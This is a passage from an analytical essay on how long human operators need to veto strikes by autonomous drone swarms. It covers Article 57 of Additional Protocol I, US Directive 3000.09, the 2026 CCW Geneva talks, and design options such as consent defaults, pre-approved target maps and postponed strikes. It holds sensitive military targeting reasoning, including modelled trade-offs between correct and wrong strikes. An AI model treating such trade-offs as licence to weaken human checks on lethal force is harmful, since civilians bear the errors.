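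The comparison holds only if the object really is a munition. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, killing two airmen, also believed they were stopping a missile.

Targets on the ground also vary in how likely they are to be civilian. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, submitted a proposal to UN talks on autonomous weapons. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would restrict these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These are much less likely to be civilian at the moment of the strike than objects that are military only because of how somebody is using them. The ICRC's example of the second kind is a bus that carried soldiers for a while and then went back to carrying civilians.

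The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using them would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. A person the weapon detects may be a civilian or a wounded, sick or surrendering soldier, all of whom the law protects.

These differences suggest that a swarm could reasonably use a shorter veto window against a tank in an empty field than against a lorry or a group of people. The case for having no window at all is weaker, because the tank's crew may be climbing out to surrender.

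### What Article 57 requires

In the model, a commander can trade a wrong strike against several correct ones, but the law of war is less flexible. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, requires military forces to take constant care to spare civilians. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must not launch it if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

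A veto window serves the last of these duties most directly. An operator who sees children climb out of a supposed troop carrier has to stop the strike, which requires a working link and enough time. This duty arises only when the mistake becomes apparent, but the duties to verify and to take constant care largely prevent a force from avoiding it by not looking. In Kabul, nobody noticed a child who was visible on the video for up to two minutes.

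A check before launch may not be enough. At the UN talks in Geneva in September 2026, Norway's delegate said that the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Israel's delegate argued that people can also exercise judgement without continuous supervision, through the system's design, its operating limits and mission planning. Both positions can be right about different strikes, because a missile battery in open desert may look the same for ten minutes while a street market changes every few seconds.

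When several military targets offer a similar advantage, Article 57 also requires the attacker to choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. A swarm that has found ten vehicles of similar value could announce the ones far from houses first and leave more time to check the rest.

The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it, so the treaty doesn't bind American forces. Customary law, the rules that states treat as binding even without a treaty, still applies to them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites the duty to verify targets as one of these rules.

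### Whether too little time means no attack

Lawyers and governments disagree about what "feasible" means. Another treaty, a protocol that restricts incendiary weapons, defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. On one reading, lack of time is such a circumstance. A soldier under fire can't study a house for an hour, so the law requires only the check he can make in the seconds he has. By the same reasoning, an attacker could check less when a target is about to vanish.

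On the other reading, a lack of time can make a particular check impossible without making the attack lawful. An attacker who can't find out whether a truck is military must not strike it. This doesn't require the impossible, because someone who isn't under attack can always hold fire.

Who causes the time pressure also matters. A soldier has few options when an enemy opens fire, but a designer who gives an operator a three-second window, or a commander who puts one operator in charge of ten simultaneous strikes, has created the pressure himself. If "feasible" depended only on the seconds left before a strike, an army could reduce its legal duties by building faster weapons.

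The two readings are closer if we separate how carefully an attacker must check a target from how certain he must be before striking. The time available can affect how much checking is required. An experienced operator may need only four seconds to recognise a tank in an open field, and a longer look would add little. The certainty required depends mainly on the rules about doubt. Article 50 of the protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt. Article 52 requires an attacker in doubt to presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not serving the military. Neither article makes an exception for a target that is leaving.

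Article 52's presumption of civilian use applies more clearly to a bus or a farmhouse than to an unidentified shape under a tarpaulin, because it covers objects known to be normally civilian. For the shape, the attacker is still bound by the duty to verify the target and by the presumption that any people he can see are civilians if there is doubt.

Governments also disagree about how much doubt is enough to trigger the presumption that a person is a civilian. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information available to him. It added that the rule doesn't override his duty to protect his troops. The treaty gives no percentage, and forbidding attacks whenever any doubt remained would rule out nearly all of them.

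The law and the model differ most clearly when a target is valuable. With H at 20, striking a truck is worthwhile in the model only if the commander is at least 95 percent sure that it is a launcher. If the launcher is worth five times as much to him, H falls to 4, and 80 percent is enough. Under the doubt rules, a one-in-five chance that the people in the truck are civilians counts the same however much the launcher matters to the war. The military advantage does count when he weighs the expected harm to bystanders.

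On the text alone, the stricter reading seems better when the target threatens nobody at that moment. A short window can be lawful if the operator has no real doubt when it closes. If he is still unsure, the strike should stop, but under management by exception it goes ahead. This is a legal objection to treating silence as permission, and making the window a few seconds longer only reduces how often the problem arises.

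Responsibility is harder to assign when the operator does not respond. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a weapon nobody was watching kills unforeseeably. An operator who was still deciding when the countdown ended might have a similar defence.

### American policy on human judgement

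The current version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but sets no minimum time for that judgment. In September 2026, Oliverio still described the 2023 version as the Pentagon's rule.

The directive requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intended, or else to stop or request further instructions. A swarm could meet that condition and still give its operator two seconds to object.

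The directive is more lenient toward weapons that choose and attack targets under an operator's supervision to defend bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Most other autonomous weapons need a review by senior officials before development and another before use. A swarm that hunted trucks and struck unless its operator objected would need both reviews. The reviewers could ask whether the veto window was long enough, but they would have to decide for themselves what "appropriate" meant for a truck that would be gone in fifteen seconds.

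### The Geneva talks in 2026

The UN talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Since 2024, a group of government experts led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch had been drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

In a final-week dispute that bore directly on veto windows, Ireland proposed that people should keep the ability to give effect to their judgement throughout the system's operation. Singapore's delegate objected that this implied constant human control and so contradicted the idea of autonomy, citing air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a human is unlikely to have the cognitive capacity to intervene meaningfully.

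Singapore's example concerns incoming threats, and the psychological evidence on reaction and awareness broadly supports it. But it is a poor argument for a short window in an offensive strike, because the attacker can usually decline to fire. Norway's delegate replied that the proposal didn't mean constant control, but that people must be able to apply their judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires it.

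Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. The distinction applies closely to short veto windows. An operator with two seconds to veto might be alert, well trained and conscientious, and still lack the capacity to stop a wrong strike.

The experts also argued about word order in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Israel's delegate said this pairing suggested continuing human control over the weapon, and welcomed a change to "control and human judgment". Norway's delegate was sceptical, and Pakistan's worried that "control" without "human" would let people claim that a machine could control itself.

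The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, with the reversed order. Press reports often give 5 September because the chair stopped the clock and the meeting ran past midnight. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair said the result included a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict.

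States had weakened the text to reach agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among those that insisted on changes. The final version dropped references to ethics and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* calls the text non-binding and says that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement. Another United Nations transcript shows that, just before the adoption, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard.

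A strike swarm with a veto window would probably fit the text's description of an autonomous weapon. The chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, and such a swarm can choose and attack a target while its operator does nothing. But the description doesn't settle how long the operator should have to veto an attack. The ICRC's delegate noted that even the draft measures on human control set no thresholds, such as a maximum area or duration.

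The draft had at least mentioned limits on how many attacks a weapon could make on its own, which matter for a swarm that can strike dozens of targets in minutes. That reference was gone by the final week, and Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked the group to restore it.

The next decision was due at the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them belonged to the convention, a majority of its 128 members, but the convention decides by consensus. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules at the conference and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

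Early on 21 November the conference agreed that government experts would work for two more years, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to A News. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC said it regretted the missed opportunity.

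Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that states should choose their own forms and methods of human control. Unless the experts agree on something firmer by 2028, each armed force will keep setting its own veto windows, subject to Article 57 and the customary rules that already bind it.

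## Ways to keep human judgement without a longer window

A commander who can't lengthen the veto window can still change what happens if the operator doesn't answer, move the human decision to a different time, or reallocate the available seconds. He can also postpone or cancel a strike that nobody has checked. These changes work differently in Trabucco's example of a vehicle fifteen seconds from a residential area.

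### Making silence block the strike

The simplest change is to keep the countdown but have the drone fire only if the operator approves, which is management by consent with a deadline. He still has ten seconds to decide, but if he runs out of time, the commander loses a strike. Under management by exception, the drone would fire anyway, and the people on the ground would bear the consequences of a strike that nobody had finished judging.

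Suppose a swarm announces 100 targets, 5 of them wrong, and the operator has 6 effective seconds for each, enough to finish half of his judgements. He recognises four in five of the wrong targets he finishes judging and never rejects a right one, and no target escapes during the countdown. If the swarm strikes unless he objects, it strikes 95 right targets and 3 wrong ones. If it strikes only when he approves, it strikes about 47 right targets and an average of 0.5 wrong ones.

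Reversing the default therefore gives up 19 correct strikes for each wrong one it prevents. This is the ratio of right to wrong targets among those still unjudged when the window closes, and it is the same at any window length if both kinds take equally long to judge. If wrong targets take twice as long, as in an earlier example, about 87 percent of them are still unjudged after 6 seconds, and the ratio falls to about 11. A commander who thinks a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a correct one is good should reverse the default in both cases.

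Requiring consent can also be faster on easy targets. If the operator approves a strike on a tank after 4 seconds, the drone can fire then instead of waiting the full 10. A target that stays for 60 seconds on average has a 6 percent chance of leaving within 4 seconds and a 15 percent chance within 10. A system that fires unless vetoed could get the same benefit from a button that ends the countdown early.

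The usual argument for management by exception is that it spares a busy operator from answering every announcement. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* suggests that the benefit is smaller than it looks. Its model of a highly automated exception system predicted that one operator could handle 36 percent fewer drones once the model included the time drones spent waiting because the operator had lost track of the situation.

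Requiring an operator's consent for each strike fails when approval becomes a habit. With a countdown running, an operator may approve a strike just to avoid losing a target that is about to vanish, and a commander who counts lapsed strikes may press operators to let fewer lapse. But if operators let half the announced strikes lapse, their commander can see that they are overloaded, whereas when strikes go ahead unless vetoed, the same overload looks like agreement.

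If the drone in Trabucco's scene needed the operator's consent to fire, it would hold its fire because the operator hasn't answered, and the vehicle would drive into the residential area. The six noncombatants would survive, and the fighters would get away for now. Requiring consent wouldn't help if the operator gave in to the countdown and approved the strike.

### Approving an area, a period and a list of targets

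A person can also decide before launch, when there is no veto countdown. They approve the kinds of target the swarm may attack, the area and the period, and the drones then strike within those limits without further approval. The December 2025 draft by CCW GGE LAWS, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, listed these limits among its measures for human control.

Michael Carey's article for the Lieber Institute proposes a map on which commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, classify the risk in each, and limit how much autonomy a drone may use there and for how long. Each type of drone would also have a certified rating. In a cell with no civilians or friendly forces, a drone with a high enough rating could attack a defined class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only drones with higher ratings could choose targets, and the rest would need direct human control.

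Carey wants a map because one set of rules can't suit a whole flight. A single drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon's position and empty enemy ground, and rules strict enough for the village would waste most of the benefit of autonomy over the empty ground. The drone would carry the map and a clock, so it could change its rules at a boundary without a radio link. When a cell's period expired, the drone would drop to its most restrictive mode until it received a new designation.

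The map also leaves a record that a veto window doesn't. After a wrong strike, investigators could ask who classified the cell, whether the classification was correct at the time and whether the drone's rating was justified. Each question is about a decision that someone had time to consider.

Brennan Deveraux makes a related argument in *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), written for the US Army War College. He holds that a human is always in control of an autonomous weapon, because people design it, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it. He wants the Pentagon to treat planning by trained and certified staff as the human judgement its policy requires. But every weapon would meet this definition, whether its use was planned carefully for one empty valley or carelessly for a whole province. His argument therefore depends on the quality of the limits set on the weapon's use.

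In the example of 100 announcements, suppose the commander allows strikes only on tracked vehicles in cells he believes to be empty, and that these limits exclude 40 announcements, including 4 of the 5 wrong ones. The swarm then strikes 59 right targets and 1 wrong one, with no veto and no delay. If the limits excluded 40 announcements at random, they would remove only 2 of the wrong ones on average, and 3 wrong strikes would go ahead.

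Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" and compares it to the advance care directives in which patients state what treatment they want in case they later can't decide. A commander would write the directive after working with the system in simulations that could slow a fast engagement down so that people could examine each decision. The comparison shows how a person can be responsible for something that happens when he isn't deciding. Unlike a patient, however, the commander would be making decisions about strangers who haven't agreed to them. Devitt says the chapter only proposes a method and doesn't set the legal or ethical limits that a directive would contain.

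On Trabucco's road, the result would depend on how close to the houses the commander had allowed strikes. At 60 kilometres an hour, a vehicle fifteen seconds away is 250 metres from the first house. A 300-metre buffer would have ruled out the strike, and a 100-metre buffer would have allowed it until six seconds before the vehicle arrived. Carey points out that a drone's estimate of its own position drifts when it can't use satellite navigation. If the error grew by 1 percent of the distance flown, a drone that had flown 10 kilometres could be off by 100 metres, the full width of the smaller buffer. A map would not have helped if the noncombatants were inside the vehicle.

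### The drone that ranked its own targets

The Swedish test of January 2026 came close to this arrangement. No person approved the drone's target, but the drone relied on a map that people had drawn, as TechRadar notes. It searched for about 200 seconds and completed the whole mission in less than 320 seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*.

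*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish developer Scaleout, describes how the company's software chose targets in an arctic strike demonstration, which Tom's Hardware treats as separate from the January one. The drone looked for missile launch vehicles, command vehicles and radar vehicles. The software scored each detection with a weighted formula and passed the highest-scoring target to the steering system. It could switch targets if something more valuable came into view. A person who launches this drone therefore approves a rule for ranking targets without knowing which vehicle the drone will pick.

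These demonstrations are good evidence that a small drone can find, rank and pursue a vehicle with no link to its operator, but much weaker evidence that a person can safely approve attacks in advance. Scaleout reports that the drone located its targets to within one or two metres, but does not report how often it chose the wrong one, and says that the detection software had difficulty in heavy fog. In the January test, people had set the limits at most a few minutes before the strike, so the situation had little time to change.

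Deveraux describes an older example from combat, an American artillery shell called Sense and Destroy Armor. Each shell released two submunitions on parachutes, and each submunition scanned a circle about 150 metres across and fired at a vehicle it found there. American forces used these shells in Iraq in 2003 and destroyed nearly 50 enemy vehicles. The gunners decided which small area the submunitions would search, and the submunitions selected targets within it a moment later.

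The Pentagon was less willing to trust a weapon that searched for longer. It developed and successfully tested the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, which could search a wide area for vehicles, but never fielded it. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary quoted by Deveraux, says officials thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or mission grew.

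### How quickly an advance decision goes stale

Civilian vehicles can enter a cell that was empty at approval. If they arrive at random, at a steady average rate, the chance that at least one has entered within t minutes of approval is 1 − exp(−t/g), where g is the average gap between arrivals in minutes. The earlier model used the same formula for targets leaving.

| Average gap between civilian arrivals | Chance of an arrival within 5 minutes | Within 30 minutes | Time until the chance reaches 5% |
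|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.3% | 2% | 74 minutes |
| One hour | 8% | 39% | 3 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 63% | Nearly 100% | 15 seconds |

An approval for empty desert could last an hour, but on a road with a car every five minutes it would last only about as long as a veto window. The risk of a wrong strike is lower than these figures, since the software would also have to mistake the car for a target or strike something close to it. But cars may arrive more often after the first explosion, when families start to flee.

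Distance gives a rougher estimate of how soon someone could reach the cell. If the nearest houses are 900 metres away, the trip takes about ten minutes on foot or one minute in a car at 54 kilometres an hour.

Carey acknowledges that keeping the designations right as the battle moves "is the real work". Jamming makes this harder. If designations expire quickly, the map stays accurate, but a drone that can't receive a new one drops to its most restrictive mode in the same conditions that made the commander want autonomy. A long expiry leaves the drone fighting on old information. Deveraux says the American rule, under which a weapon that can't get new guidance must return to base or destroy itself, already burdens units that have poor communications.

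Drones could update the map themselves. Scaleout's drones share their detections whenever a link is available and store them when it isn't, so a drone that detected a bus could alert the others. But if its software doesn't recognise the bus, or mistakes it for a troop carrier, the cell will still look empty of civilians.

### Giving a radar site and a person different seconds

A force that keeps the veto window could vary its length according to risk. In the earlier model, suppose a radar in an open field stays in place for ten minutes on average, 1 percent of such announcements are wrong, and H, the harm weight, is 5 because few people are nearby. The best window is about 11 seconds. For trucks near a village that stay for 60 seconds on average, with 10 percent of announcements wrong and H at 20, the best window is about 22 seconds. A 16-second window for both would be too long for the radar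 and too short for the trucks.

Some targets may need a different kind of control. The ICRC's proposed ban would involve no veto countdown. Deveraux says the Pentagon could bar autonomous attacks on people and on wheeled military vehicles that are easy to confuse with civilian ones. He warns that allowing only easily recognised targets, such as air defences and tracked vehicles, would make the weapons less useful. He prefers to forbid attacks on a few kinds of target and leave commanders to judge the rest.

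How easily an action can be undone also matters. If the swarm can jam a radar before destroying it, a mistaken jamming does little harm and needs hardly any check, and the operator can examine the radar while it is jammed. A strike on a group of people can't be undone, so putting radars and people in a single category of "military targets" would hide the most important difference between them.

The weak point is that the software may also choose the category. If it mistakes a truck near the village for a radar vehicle, the operator has 11 seconds instead of 22 to veto the strike, and the catch rate falls from 78 percent to 64 percent on the target that the software got wrong. These errors probably cluster. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city, where there are also far more civilians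 to mistake for something else.

A designer can reduce this risk by basing the category on something other than the classification. Carey's cells would do that, since a hospital is on the map however the software classifies the vehicle parked beside it. The swarm could also use the longest window whenever the software's confidence was low or two sensors disagreed. Neither measure would help if the software misclassified a vehicle with high confidence in a cell that somebody had marked as empty.

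Different windows also change which target the operator looks at first. If the swarm announces a radar and a truck together, the radar's countdown runs out first, so he will probably deal with it first. If he uses its full 11 seconds, he has only 11 left for the truck, and his catch rate for it falls to 64 percent again. To prevent this, the screen would have to show the riskier strike first, and the radar's announcement might have to lapse.

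The person who most wants a strike is a poor choice to set the categories. Deveraux suggests that higher headquarters should control the release of autonomous weapons sent deep into enemy territory, while brigades or battalions control the release of less controversial ones. Veto windows could work the same way, with a higher headquarters setting the minimum and local commanders allowed only to lengthen it. Deveraux would also accept less certainty about targets when the enemy is overwhelming a position or the mission is in danger of failure. The first condition resembles self-defence, but the second would let almost any commander shorten the check by saying that the mission was behind schedule.

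The category for Trabucco's vehicle depends on whether the system uses the vehicle's current location or the place where the weapon will land. The vehicle is in a remote place when the countdown starts, which suggests a short window. If the system uses the landing place, the residential category applies and the window is perhaps 22 seconds. The vehicle will be among the houses by the end of that window, so the longer window amounts to a decision not to strike it on that road.

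### Watching now and striking later

If the drones can keep the target vehicle in view, the operator doesn't have to decide before it moves away. He can postpone the strike, keep watching, and approve it when the vehicle comes back into the open. The extra flying time gives him more time to think, within the limits of batteries, cover and weather described earlier.

Postponing works well with the reversed default, under which a strike needs the operator's approval. Of the 100 announcements above, half lapsed because the operator had not finished checking. If the drones could keep 70 percent of those targets within reach until he had, the swarm would strike about 81 right targets and fewer than one wrong one, compared with 95 and 3 when strikes go ahead unless he vetoes them. The 70 percent is invented, and a swarm could manage it only if the announcements came slowly, since the twenty small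 drones in the earlier example could keep only five trucks under constant watch.

Part of the software needed to postpone a strike already exists. When Scaleout's drone loses sight of its target, it stores the last position, flies there and resumes the pursuit if it detects the target again. In the demonstration, the pursuit continued even when detection lapsed and the target moved. But Scaleout describes a confidence threshold for resuming and no check that the vehicle is the same one, so a system that postpones strikes should require the operator to judge the target again.

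Postponing also gives the operator another choice. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulator study, some operators could request delays in their arrival times at targets. Those who also had explicit automated recommendations became fixated on perfecting their whole schedule. An operator with a "later" button and six vehicles waiting might likewise focus on arranging the queue.

The drone's battery may create a new deadline, because many loitering munitions can't land again. When the battery runs low, the commander must either strike something or lose the weapon. Paul Scharre, whom Deveraux quotes, thinks this waste is one reason commanders hesitated to launch such munitions without a known target. Drones that can return to base avoid the problem, and the loss is small if the drone costs $400.

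Trabucco's vehicle is an easy case for this method. A Reaper can stay in the air for many hours, so it could follow the vehicle through the residential area until it was on the road beyond. The fifteen seconds would matter only if the occupants were about to attack someone, or got out and disappeared among the houses. The operator might also see children get in or out, which could change his mind about whether to strike as well as when.

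### Letting the target go

The strictest rule is that the swarm doesn't strike a target that nobody can check in time. This is stricter than reversing the default because it also forbids hurried approvals. If a force decides that a check needs 16 seconds of thought and 4 seconds of overhead, as in the earlier example, the swarm doesn't strike a target it announces with less than 20 seconds left, even if the operator presses "approve".

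The share of targets lost under this rule depends on how long they stay. If the swarm always waits the full 20 seconds, it loses about 3 percent of targets when their average stay is ten minutes, 28 percent when it is one minute and 74 percent when it is fifteen seconds. The rule could therefore have little effect on strikes against parked launchers but prevent most strikes on vehicles that dash between woods.

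The rule is hard to apply because the drones can't predict exactly when a target will leave. A swarm that declined strikes based on predicted departures would give up some targets that would have stayed. It is safer to start the check anyway and cancel if the target leaves first. A fixed minimum checking time would also delay some obvious cases, such as a tank that an experienced operator recognises in four seconds, so a force might let a second person confirm the approval instead of making everyone wait.

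Once enemy crews learned that a swarm needs 20 seconds, they would cross open ground in 15, or stay near civilians whose presence lengthens the check. This would make strikes less effective, but a shorter window would give crews a similar incentive to move faster and would let through more mistakes.

The rule is hardest to defend when the target is about to kill people. If a launcher crew will fire in ten seconds, letting the crew go may lead to more deaths than a hasty strike would. A force could make an exception for a launch that someone can see, provided the exception doesn't extend to every launcher that might fire one day. For a target that threatens nobody then, the rule fits the duty to verify and the treatment of doubt discussed in the previous section.

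Trabucco's vehicle would get away because fifteen seconds is less than twenty. The commander would know this before the flight and could plan for it by putting the Reaper where it would detect vehicles sooner.

### The five changes compared

| Change | Lost targets | Wrong strikes | The human's real influence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence blocks the strike | More, when the operator runs out of time | Fewer, unless he approves in a hurry | Strong on each strike he has time to judge | Simulator experiments on consent and exception, with mixed results |
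| Approval before launch | None to waiting, but everything outside the limits | Depends on the software and the age of the approval | Strong on the operation, none on the single strike | Combat use over small areas, and demonstrations in Sweden. The Lieber map is only a proposal |
| Windows that vary with risk | Fewer low-risk targets, more high-risk ones | Fewer, except where the category is wrong | Greatest where the harm would be worst | Proposal |
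| Watch and strike later | Fewer, while drones and batteries last | Fewer, if watching brings new evidence | Strong, with time for questions | Pursuit software demonstrated, but not the rule |
| No strike without time to check | Most, among brief exposures | Fewest | Strong, because haste can't replace judgement | Proposal |

The experiments on consent and exception compared ways of supervising a few simulated drones but didn't vary the deadline, so even the best-tested change has no measured catch rate. The combat and demonstration evidence for approval before launch is about the weapons, and nobody appears to have published a trial in which civilians entered a cell after a commander had approved it. Researchers could run one in a simulator by having officers set the limits and then changing the scene after 5, 30 and 60 minutes.

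A commander can use both the map and approval of individual strikes. Carey treats the map as a replacement for approving each strike, but he accepts that fibre-optic drones keep their link and that some places still allow deliberate approval. A swarm could follow the map everywhere and also need an operator's consent wherever the link works. At the Geneva talks, according to a UN transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the agreed text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a force could rely on the map alone, even where an operator with a working link and a spare minute could have looked at the truck.
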